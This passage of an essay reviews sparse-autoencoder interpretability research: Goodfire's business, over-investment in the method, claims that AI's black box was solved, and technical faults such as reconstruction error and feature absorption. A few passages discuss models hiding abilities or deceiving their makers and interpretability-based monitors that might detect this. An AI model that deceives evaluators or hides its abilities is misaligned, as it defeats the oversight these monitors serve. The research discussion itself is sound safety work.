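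Goodfire must have been founded within a few months of Golden Gate Claude, a good moment for the method, since it had already raised money in August 2024 and described itself as less than a year old in April 2025. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, promised developers precise control over a model's output and compared this to "brain surgery". She did not name a technique, but the company's first preview, an interface for Llama 3 8B, used a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* said the aim was to let users see for themselves what the method could and could not do.

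Goodfire followed with its Ember platform in December 2024. According to Contrary Research, the company trained sparse autoencoders for it on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model. Customers accessed the latents through Goodfire's servers and could use them to change what the model wrote or as inputs to a classifier. Goodfire also released several of its autoencoders openly.

In an example from SiliconANGLE (2025), a developer types a request for the model to put puns in all its answers, and Ember finds the parts of the model to change and updates them. The developer could simply ask the model for puns, so this example is a weak reason to buy the product. AxBench had found prompting far better at this sort of task. It tested other dictionaries on smaller models, so it doesn't establish how well Ember worked, but it weakened the case for selling this kind of control.

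Goodfire moved towards other uses. Its early partners included the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation whose co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. By February 2026, the company described two main lines of business in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. One was shaping models during training and monitoring them afterwards. It reported halving a language model's hallucinations (false statements) by using interpretability in reinforcement learning. The other was extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models. It reported identifying a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease from a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active).

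Both are very different from amplifying a latent in a chatbot. Goodfire wrote that it had developed "novel techniques to decompose model internals". These could include methods derived from the sparse autoencoder, but the company was no longer asking investors to fund sparse autoencoders in particular.

### The talks with OpenAI

In November 2026, news came out that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

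Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable in another role. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from within the company. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all of which test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

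Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI was getting the help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. It does differ from an independent audit, which would be mainly for the public.

Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 study of neurons and circuits in an image model, and OpenAI's 2023 work on automatically describing neurons. His reputation therefore doesn't rest on sparse autoencoders, and as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's interest in Goodfire didn't either.

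### Which money followed the method?

The $7 million that Goodfire raised in August 2024 is the strongest candidate for money that followed results from sparse autoencoders. The company raised it three months after the Sonnet paper, and its first two products depended on the method. But the investors gave broader reasons. In *Goodfire Building Interpretable AI*, Lightspeed predicted that governments would require companies to explain what their AI systems do, and that businesses would need tools for this. Lightspeed described Goodfire's technology as "AI models that can interpret other models", which fits a sparse autoencoder, but its commercial argument would apply to any method that worked.

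Personal ties mattered too. Work-Bench, which invested in Goodfire's 2024 and 2025 rounds, had known Ho for years and had backed his previous company. It attributed its investment to "community & long-term conviction" in *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, so it might well have funded Ho to do something else.

Anthropic, which knew more about the method than any other investor, joined Goodfire's April 2025 round. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the field as a whole, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The announcement also credited Goodfire's researchers with pioneering sparse autoencoders, so the method still had some value as a credential.

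Goodfire's April 2025 round was announced about three weeks after Google DeepMind's team said it was making basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Investors usually agree terms well before a round is announced, so they may not have known about DeepMind's decision. The investors of 2026 had nearly a year to consider that decision and put in three times as much. By then Goodfire had other results to show, and investors were paying high prices for many kinds of AI companies. Sparse autoencoders probably helped Goodfire get started by giving it something to sell when interpretability had few products, but they account for little of the company's current value.

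### Was the field over-invested?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had done much of the investing in sparse autoencoders themselves, speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them. They argued that investing so much had made most sense when the method seemed likely to transform everything else the field wanted to do. They no longer expected that after a disappointing project of their own and several by other groups in which simpler methods did better.

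They did not treat any one of these failures as decisive, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method. But the shortage of successes worried them. If sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find a realistic task on which they beat the alternatives.

Smith and colleagues wanted researchers to spend much less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why dictionaries fail, but they did not call for everyone to stop. They still thought dictionaries were useful for exploring strange behaviour in a model, and that some of the flaws might be fixable. They also suggested looking for ways to get a dictionary of acceptable quality with much less compute. Someone who only wants a useful tool, and has given up on finding a model's true concepts, has less reason to spend compute on the best possible dictionary.

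The charge that autoencoders crowded out other research is hard to test without knowing what people would have done instead. Google DeepMind's team turned to comparing models before and after further training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. Reasoning models only became prominent in late 2024, so autoencoders can hardly have crowded out the study of them before then. They could more plausibly have displaced work on the other two subjects, or the analysis of circuits by hand, which became less common as autoencoders spread.

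Linear probes are perhaps the clearest case of neglect. A probe is a simple classifier that anyone with labelled examples can train in minutes. In 2025 the team was surprised by how well probes could detect harmful requests, and thought developers could already use them to monitor advanced models cheaply. It would probably have learned this earlier if it had spent less of 2024 on dictionaries.

The main defence of concentrating so much effort on one method is that it produced tools everyone could share. Neuronpedia, SAELens and Gemma Scope all came out of this period. So did *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, a common set of tests that scores dictionaries on eight measures. Its 15 authors include Neuronpedia's founder, both maintainers of SAELens and several members of Google DeepMind's team. A field split among many methods might not have cooperated in this way. But *SAEBench*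 also provides evidence against the concentration, since it notes that most earlier work had measured progress with proxies of unclear practical relevance.

The concentration of effort on sparse dictionary learning also helped researchers find mistakes. When few people were working on the method, a mistake in Conjecture's sparsity penalty went unnoticed for months. In 2024, other researchers tested Anthropic's extra loss term for dead latents and Anthropic dropped it, all within about three months.

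That speed applied mainly to details of training. Researchers were much slower to test whether a dictionary was better than a probe or a prompt, although they could have tested this on a small model in 2023. When they did, open dictionaries such as Gemma Scope made the comparison easier, so the investment in dictionaries helped produce some of the evidence against investing in them.

Scaling the method in early 2024 is fairly easy to defend, because the one-layer results were striking and the only way to find out whether they would carry over to a large model was to try. The many new designs that followed are harder to justify, because they mostly improved sparsity and reconstruction before anyone had established that improving these made a dictionary more useful.

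## What were people led to expect?

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had found better units than neurons for understanding a language model, and that it hoped to use them eventually to make models safer. The main press coverage included both the hopes and the caveats. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm outside the field, made the boldest statement. It told the US president and the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, which is that nobody can follow an AI model's reasoning.

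Researchers' own expectations ranged from modest to very ambitious. The most modest was that latents would be a better unit of analysis than neurons, which only requires them to be easier to interpret. Some hoped for a list of a model's concepts, which would also have to be nearly complete. Others hoped to detect deception. That might take only a few latents, but they would have to be active whenever the model deceives someone and inactive when it merely reads about lying. The most ambitious hope was to show that a model is safe by listing everything in it.

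### A better unit than the neuron

In October 2023, Anthropic announced that there were "better units of analysis than individual neurons". Blind human ratings gave good evidence for this modest claim in its one-layer model. Anthropic also called neurons that nobody could interpret "a serious roadblock", and said its team now felt, for the first time, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

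The team could not reliably check that second statement, because it still had no satisfactory way to measure how good a dictionary was. The announcement did present the statement as a feeling, and it stated that the results came from small models.

In May 2024, after the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Chris Olah told The New York Times that interpretability was still far from solved, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He probably meant the problem of neurons with mixed meanings, which Anthropic had called a roadblock in October 2023. The article also ran in the Deccan Herald as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*.

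Olah's relief makes more sense given what people had expected. According to Amodei, the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could work out what was happening inside these models. Someone who had feared complete failure could reasonably celebrate a partial success, but a newspaper reader who didn't know that history might take this to mean the problem was nearly solved.

### A list of a model's concepts

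Anthropic titled its May 2024 announcement "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model" and described the work as the first detailed look inside a modern commercial model. Calling the work a map suggests that it covers the whole model. Axios used the same image in its headline, *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), although the article's first sentence said that the researchers had mapped only "portions".

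The main articles explained how incomplete the list of features was. Axios quoted the paper's doubt about whether a complete list was "even the right frame". Perrigo's TIME article, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (2024), reported that finding every feature with current techniques would take more computing power than training Claude had. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had found roughly 10 million features, and that Olah thought the largest models probably contained billions.

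Hopes of a complete list of a model's concepts were stronger among researchers than in the newspapers. In March 2025, a member of Google DeepMind's team recalled that the initial hopes for sparse autoencoders had been "very ambitious". Researchers wanted to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break down a model's activity completely. The first hope is much less demanding than the last, because a dictionary can find an unexpected concept while missing most of the others.

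### Watching for deception

In October 2023, Anthropic hoped that its features would "eventually" let it monitor and steer a model from the inside. By May 2024, it had found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, secrecy and biological weapons, which made monitoring and steering easier to picture.

Perrigo explained that safety researchers wanted such a monitor because the main way to look for dangerous behaviour was to chat with a model, and a model clever enough to deceive its makers could hide its abilities. Dario Amodei compared these chats to interviewing a person, and said he would rather scan the brain. He thought Anthropic's experiments were the start of something like an X-ray or MRI for AI models.

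Olah was more careful. He told Perrigo that if researchers could really understand these systems, which "would require a lot of progress", they might be able to tell a model that is safe from one that only appears safe. He also said that interpretability had long been "on its own island", with only a distant hope of connecting with AI safety, and that this was no longer true. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* likewise quoted Anthropic as saying that the discovery "could, in the future" help make models safer. Templeton and colleagues were more cautious still, writing that their work had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety.

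Anthropic went further with its business customers. Its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*, undated but written after the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, begins by saying that nobody understands how large language models work. It describes hypothetical techniques that could warn when a model is being deceptive, and says that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model produced a given output. This would help companies in heavily regulated industries, such as finance, justify decisions made with AI.

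The sheet says the research is at an early stage and much remains to be done. Even so, an audit trail is a lot to promise from dictionary learning. The Sonnet dictionaries could list concepts active at the one layer they covered, but an auditor would also need to know which of them caused the answer, and how.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic had. One participant in an online discussion of the paper suggested that if Anthropic found the latent for honesty, it could turn that latent up as it had the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model would then have to say what it believed. They doubted that anyone would find such a latent except by luck, and worried that a model altered this way might be unable to mention opinions it disagreed with.

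Another participant questioned whether knowing which concepts are active in a model would be enough. In a model looking for cancer treatments, the concepts of viruses and human death will often be active. A monitor that watches for those concepts would raise the alarm constantly, because it can't distinguish a plan to prevent deaths from a plan to cause them. To make that distinction, researchers would also need to know how the model connects its concepts.

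Press coverage could also strengthen a claim without inventing anything. The New York Times asked Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist, to comment on a summary of the research. Andreas called the research a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible, and said that understanding models would help people build better tools for controlling them. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* cited Andreas for the hope that AI companies "will soon have much more control over their creations", although he did not say "soon" in his comments to The New York Times.

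### Safe because everything is on the list

Some researchers hoped to do more than detect when a model lies. They wanted to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous, a plan they called enumerative safety. If they found nothing dangerous, they could conclude that the model was safe. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that going through all of a model's features might help show that it would never deliberately deceive people, though they said it was not yet clear how to show this.

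This plan is appealing because it would cover situations nobody has tested. Ordinary testing shows how a model behaves only on the prompts testers try. A complete list of what the model can represent might rule out some kinds of behaviour on any prompt.

A safety check would also require a far better dictionary than any other use. Someone exploring a model loses little if one concept is missing, but that gap could make a safety check fail. The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million live latents. If Sonnet had one billion features, fewer than Olah guessed for the largest models, that dictionary would cover about 1.2% of them, even if every latent matched a different feature. The descriptions would have to be right too, because a dangerous latent described as harmless would pass the check. The New York Times pointed out that even a complete list of features would not be enough to explain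 how the model works.

Anthropic did not promise any of this in its October 2023 announcement. The closest it came was to say that not knowing why a network behaves as it does makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe". But a critic of the May 2024 paper wrote that people on Anthropic's team commonly described enumerative safety as their way of testing for hidden deception. The critic thought it would probably take much harder technology and more precise results to get more than "a bit or two of evidence" this way. One bit of evidence changes the odds by a factor of two, so two bits of reassuring evidence would lower an estimated 50% chance that a model is deceptive to 20%.

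Sam Marks, who had shared some of the first open dictionaries, wrote in 2025 that many people, "maybe most", had been excited about sparse autoencoders as a step towards enumerative safety. He had not fully realised this until another researcher's comment made it clear. Marks himself had treated the autoencoder as a fancy way of clustering activations, with some connection to how the model works. He reasoned that if interpretability would ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Two people could therefore both have been excited about the method in 2024 but expected very different things from it.

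### Andreessen Horowitz and the black box

The claim that the black box problem was over dates from about a month after Anthropic's one-layer results. By 3 November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz had sent an open letter to President Biden, who had just issued an executive order on AI. McNamara (2023), one of the signatories, wrote that day in *Open Source AI* that they feared the order's broad definitions would hold back open-source AI.

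*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website by critics of the AI industry, reproduces the sentence in question. In it, the signatories acknowledge that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the black box, but say that recent progress in the industry has "resolved this issue" and so guarantees that open-source models can be trusted. The sentence gives no details of that progress. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

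Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). He wrote that the AI industry had "now solved this problem", but cited no research. He was arguing that open-source software is safer because thousands of people can read the code and find its flaws. That argument does not carry over easily to AI models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but they are billions of unlabelled numbers, and people cannot find a flaw in the model's reasoning by reading them.

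Andreessen Horowitz also made the claim to a House of Lords inquiry. Its submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, shares whole passages with Casado's Senate statement, with Britain in place of America. The phrase "America's AI leadership is crucial" remains in a sentence about China. The firm seems to have repeated the claim as part of a stock lobbying text, which makes it less likely that someone there had studied a particular paper and misread it.

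Researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation" (If Anyone Builds It). Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work. Scott Alexander, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2024, noted "some recent promising first steps" in interpretability but said that no AI researcher would support the claim (archived in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*). He concluded that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury.

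Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the statement was not true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added that he didn't care much about the issue. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article about the firm's campaign against a California AI bill, reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter page months after retracting it. *If Anyone Builds It* said there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

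The claim does not seem to have persuaded everyone in Parliament. In a May 2024 report, summarised in Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, another committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI. The committee recommended stronger testing of models' outputs in case nobody can follow how models produce them.

### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Sonnet paper came out, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The first three were things that interpretability researchers had done before. Most of the others would have shown that the method could compete with existing techniques at something useful, and he thought each of them unlikely. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists his probabilities:

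| Prediction | Probability | Did the paper do it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| people judge by eye whether latents make sense | 99% | yes | +0.01 |
| change the model's output through hand-picked latents | 95% | yes | +0.05 |
| show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | yes | +0.20 |
| fine-tune a model through its latents and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | no | −0.20 |
| use the autoencoder to block abilities that its training data did not cover | 20% | no | −0.20 |
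| find and fix a harmful behaviour that its training data did cover, as well as other methods can | 25% | no | −0.25 |
| find and fix a new fault that its training data did not cover | 5% | no | −0.05 |
| detect unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | no | −0.15 |
| make a model more robust by training it while disturbing its latents | 10% | no | −0.10 |
| make edits that the researchers had not chosen to suit the latents | 5% | no | −0.05 |
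| **Total** | | | **−0.74** |

Under Casper's rule, the paper gained 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it didn't do, where p is the probability he had given. Its score is therefore the number of things it did minus the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities sum to 3.74, so Casper expected the paper to do 3.74 of the ten things on average. It did three, so its score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

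Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, but the score is weak evidence of this. He had thought each of the first three outcomes more likely than not and each of the other seven less likely than not, and he was right about all ten. His probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the seven would happen if they were independent, and a higher chance if they tended to succeed or fail together. The result was therefore well within what he should have expected.

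The score also depended on how Anthropic divided its work into papers. A member of Google DeepMind's team raised this objection to a second list, which Casper published later in 2024 and applied to the next paper from any of the three big laboratories. The team member said that if DeepMind had a good result on one item, it would probably publish that result without waiting for others, and recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date instead. Casper thought this was a good point and promised not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing but did it really well.

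The question on the Manifold market was whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the original ten within a year, on a model about as good as Sonnet. The market's creator resolved it as "no" in June 2025, after inviting anyone who disagreed to make a case. The first three had already happened, so a "yes" required five more, and the "no" doesn't show whether researchers had managed one or two more.

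### Was the research oversold?

Casper praised the Sonnet paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but his larger complaint was about how Anthropic presented its work. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing" explained the company's approach better than practical safety work did, meaning that research might serve mainly to make a company look responsible. He wrote that Anthropic's interpretability papers did not go through peer review, yet each came with a wave of promotional posts, and the Sonnet paper also came with an article in The New York Times. He also objected that the company kept showing hand-picked examples instead of testing its methods against others on practical tasks.

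Casper also objected to sweeping statements in the paper, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true of many latents, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the method makes a large model understandable. He thought such presentation had consequences and gave the Andreessen Horowitz claim as an example.

One commenter who agreed with most of Casper's post thought this example was unfair, because Anthropic had said clearly, both in Olah's interview and in the paper, that the problem was far from solved. In the paper, the team admitted that it was unclear whether the training objective captured what they really cared about. The commenter blamed only Andreessen Horowitz for the error. Another person wrote that the firm was lying to governments and had not been misled by anyone's hype.

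Casper replied that these points were basically fair, but that when the public or a government comes to believe interpretability is solved, someone has to ask where the idea came from. He thought it somewhat reasonable to expect researchers to write defensively, to make it harder for people with an interest in misusing their statements to do so, though he recognised that this was annoying to ask and might not be worth the effort.

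The firm made its claim in November 2023, so Anthropic's sweeping statements of May 2024 cannot have caused it. If Anthropic's work prompted the claim at all, the most likely source is the October announcement, which was about small models. Even its most optimistic sentence mentioned an obstacle that the team had yet to overcome. Concluding from this that the problem was "resolved" required ignoring most of the text, and the firm had a political reason to do so. It is fairer to blame Anthropic for its own milder exaggerations, such as the one about the audit trail.

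Other replies defended the paper's aims. One reader argued that finding out whether the method worked on a large model was important in itself, and that outsiders could run many of the tests Casper wanted but could not run that one. The same reader thought eye-catching results helped build excitement about interpretability. Another suggested that hype is useful because it attracts people who want to find the flaws.

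The critic who had doubted enumerative safety wrote that other people had consistently overrated the team's papers, and that the team could do more to prevent this. The critic thought overrating was a particular problem for interpretability because one of the field's main aims is to detect subtle and dangerous faults. A developer who overrates the tools might trust a model they had not checked properly.

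Casper himself expected the method to be proven before long. Later in 2024, Nanda posted a forecasting question on whether sparse autoencoders or another kind of dictionary learning would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper thought was surprisingly low.

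## What warning signs appeared during 2024?

Between March and October 2024, researchers, many of whom worked on sparse autoencoders themselves, reported most of the weaknesses now associated with the method. Dictionaries missed part of what a model represents and distorted some of what they captured. Some features were circles rather than single directions, and hardly anyone had tested whether latents outperformed simpler methods on a given task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their largest dictionaries in the middle of this period.

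### Errors that do more damage than noise

A dictionary's reconstruction of an activation always differs from the original. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, published on 29 March, Gurnee (2024) compared this error with random errors of the same size. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens and replaced the activation at one layer with either the reconstruction from Bloom's dictionaries or a random point equally far from the original. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

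Neither shrinkage nor errors building up over a passage explained the gap. When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the reconstruction still changed the model's predictions more than twice as much as a random point did. Many reconstructions were no worse than a random point, but others were far worse, with no obvious pattern in which tokens were affected. Gurnee took this as a sign that the errors are systematic, and that reducing them further might not make a dictionary more faithful to the model.

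Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite two follow-up studies in which the gap Gurnee found disappears if the baseline is an error that points along the difference between two real activations. A random error spreads over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, probably including many directions that later layers hardly use. Real activations differ from each other in directions the model does use, and a dictionary's errors apparently lie in such directions too. That makes the errors less strange, but they can still do harm because the model uses those directions.

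Simpler measurements also showed the harm. The worst dictionaries in Bloom's release raised loss by about 0.3, which one reader pointed out is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. In June, OpenAI estimated that its reconstruction harmed GPT-4 as much as a 90% cut in training compute would. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, wrote that results like these might be due to poor training, to part of the signal being too dense for a sparse method, or to the method's fundamental assumptions being "wrong on some level".

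### Dark matter

In October, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied what the reconstruction error contains, calling it dark matter after the unseen mass in astronomy. They started from OpenAI's scaling formula, in which a share of the variance remains unexplained even for a dictionary of unlimited size. Logan Smith had also co-written the September 2023 paper that made the method popular.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" examined the errors that open dictionaries made on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It tested whether a single fixed matrix could predict the error from the activation. If a dictionary has no latent for some feature, that feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a matrix that reads off the feature's direction can predict it. The best matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on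 the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, at 70% to 95% of the variance.

The nonlinear error, the part that no matrix could predict, was more worrying. In the middle layers it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well than the others reconstructed the linear part, and their latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error also raised the model's loss in proportion to the error's size.

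If the trend continues, bigger dictionaries will learn more features but never remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues tried two remedies, which give some idea of the cause. A slower search for better latent values reduced the error only slightly, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. Predicting the error from the outputs of dictionaries at earlier layers reduced it more.

### Concepts without a latent

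In May, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their own largest Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for many of the London boroughs that Sonnet could name. They also found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. A user looking only at the smallest dictionary would have seen no sign that earthquakes were missing. To notice such a gap, someone has to think of the concept, check that the model can use it, and then search for a latent.

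*Decoding Dark Matter* (November 2024) proposed specialised autoencoders for rare concepts. These suit a researcher who already knows which subject to examine, but they are less useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, which was a hope for dictionary learning.

### When splitting hides the broad concept

In 2023, feature splitting had seemed to be a harmless effect of larger dictionaries dividing concepts more finely. The dictionaries trained on Sonnet seemed to fit this view. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven.

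A broad latent may not survive in a larger dictionary. Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a post from December 2024, gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary with 25,000 latents, the closest match responded only to variants of "she". The names had their own latents, and nothing in the pattern of activity indicated that the model treats Lily as a girl's name. Anyone tracing a computation that depends on "female" would have to follow it through many separate name latents.

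Dictionaries can also merge concepts that the model represents separately, a risk Bricken and colleagues had raised in October 2023. If a model represents ten colours and ten shapes independently, twenty latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With a hundred latents for combinations such as "red triangle", only one needs to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Anders, Neo and colleagues showed this merging in toy models in March 2024. Later that year, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by a first and broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

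### The latent that skips "short"

In September 2024, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues) described a less visible fault, which it called absorption. A latent can appear to have a clear meaning yet stay off in cases that plainly fit it, because a more specific latent activates instead.

The main example in "A is for Absorption" is latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary, which responds to words beginning with S. It detects these words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not respond to the word "short". Another latent, 1085, responds to "short" in its various spellings.

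To see why training produces this, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Both have length one and they are at right angles. The word "sun" gives the activation s, leaving aside its other features, and "short" gives s + w. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Clean dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
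| Directions | s and w | s and (s + w)/√2 |
| Latents active on "sun" | one, at 1 | one, at 1 |
| Latents active on "short" | two, each at 1 | one, at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on "short", before multiplying by λ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The second dictionary incurs a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else. An ordinary encoder can produce absorption. If its row for the S latent is s − w, the latent outputs 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

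The saving depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". If w sometimes appeared alone, the merged latent would add an unwanted s that no other latent could subtract. Chanin and colleagues tested this in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared only in that pair. Such pairs are common in language, since every poodle is a dog and every comma is a punctuation mark.

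They also confirmed that the "short" latent supplies the first-letter information when the main S latent doesn't activate. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly. Removing the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to give the word's first letter. After they took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

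Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries they had trained themselves. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent activates weakly instead of not at all. No dictionary matched the linear probe at recognising first letters.

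Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. One of the same dictionaries had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a user who finds both has lost nothing. With absorption, a latent fails to activate on some examples it should cover, and users can't discover this by reading the examples that do activate it. A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap.

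By December 2024, *SAEBench* included a version of the test from *A is for Absorption*. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop that year and as an oral presentation at the main conference a year later.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, also appeared in December. Noa Nabeshima published it first. A week later, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* presented the same idea, which another group had developed independently and given the same name. The two groups then wrote a joint paper.

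A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first latents, the next uses those and some more, and the largest uses them all. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The joint paper also used OpenAI's extra term for dead latents.

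If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for S but not the one for "short", its squared error on "short" depends on whether the S latent is active. When the latent is inactive, the small reconstruction misses both s and w, and the error is 2. When it is active, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the word either way, so leaving the S latent inactive now adds 1 to the loss each time "short" occurs.

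Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their dictionaries had 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. They compared them with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. With 40 latents active on average, the results were:

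| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train, but they were better at removing one concept without disturbing others. On almost every measure, they improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that these faults come from short-sighted training objectives rather than fundamental limits of the method.

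For absorption, a tenfold reduction supports that view well, though it comes from a single test about spelling. The fix relies on small dictionaries learning broad concepts cleanly, which they don't always do. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for all words beginning with S, a fifth of which also have the feature w. If s is the direction for "begins with S", the squared error is lowest when the latent's direction tilts about 13 degrees from s towards w, because this recovers a little of w on the words that have it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) named this effect and found it worse in narrow dictionaries, which include the inner groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder. It also proposed an improved Matryoshka design to address the problem.

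One reader of Nabeshima's post expected absorption to persist wherever the specific feature is much stronger than the general one, because training would then learn the specific one first. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the Matryoshka design does not guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next. In work for ICLR 2026, Cui, Zhang and colleagues proved that, even if the superposition hypothesis is right, ordinary sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover a model's true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

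### Features that are circles

All these problems arise even if every feature is a single direction. In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features are not single directions. They looked for features that need two or more dimensions and don't break down into simpler ones. This excludes latitude and longitude, which are two roughly independent numbers, and dog breeds, which are alternatives that never occur together.

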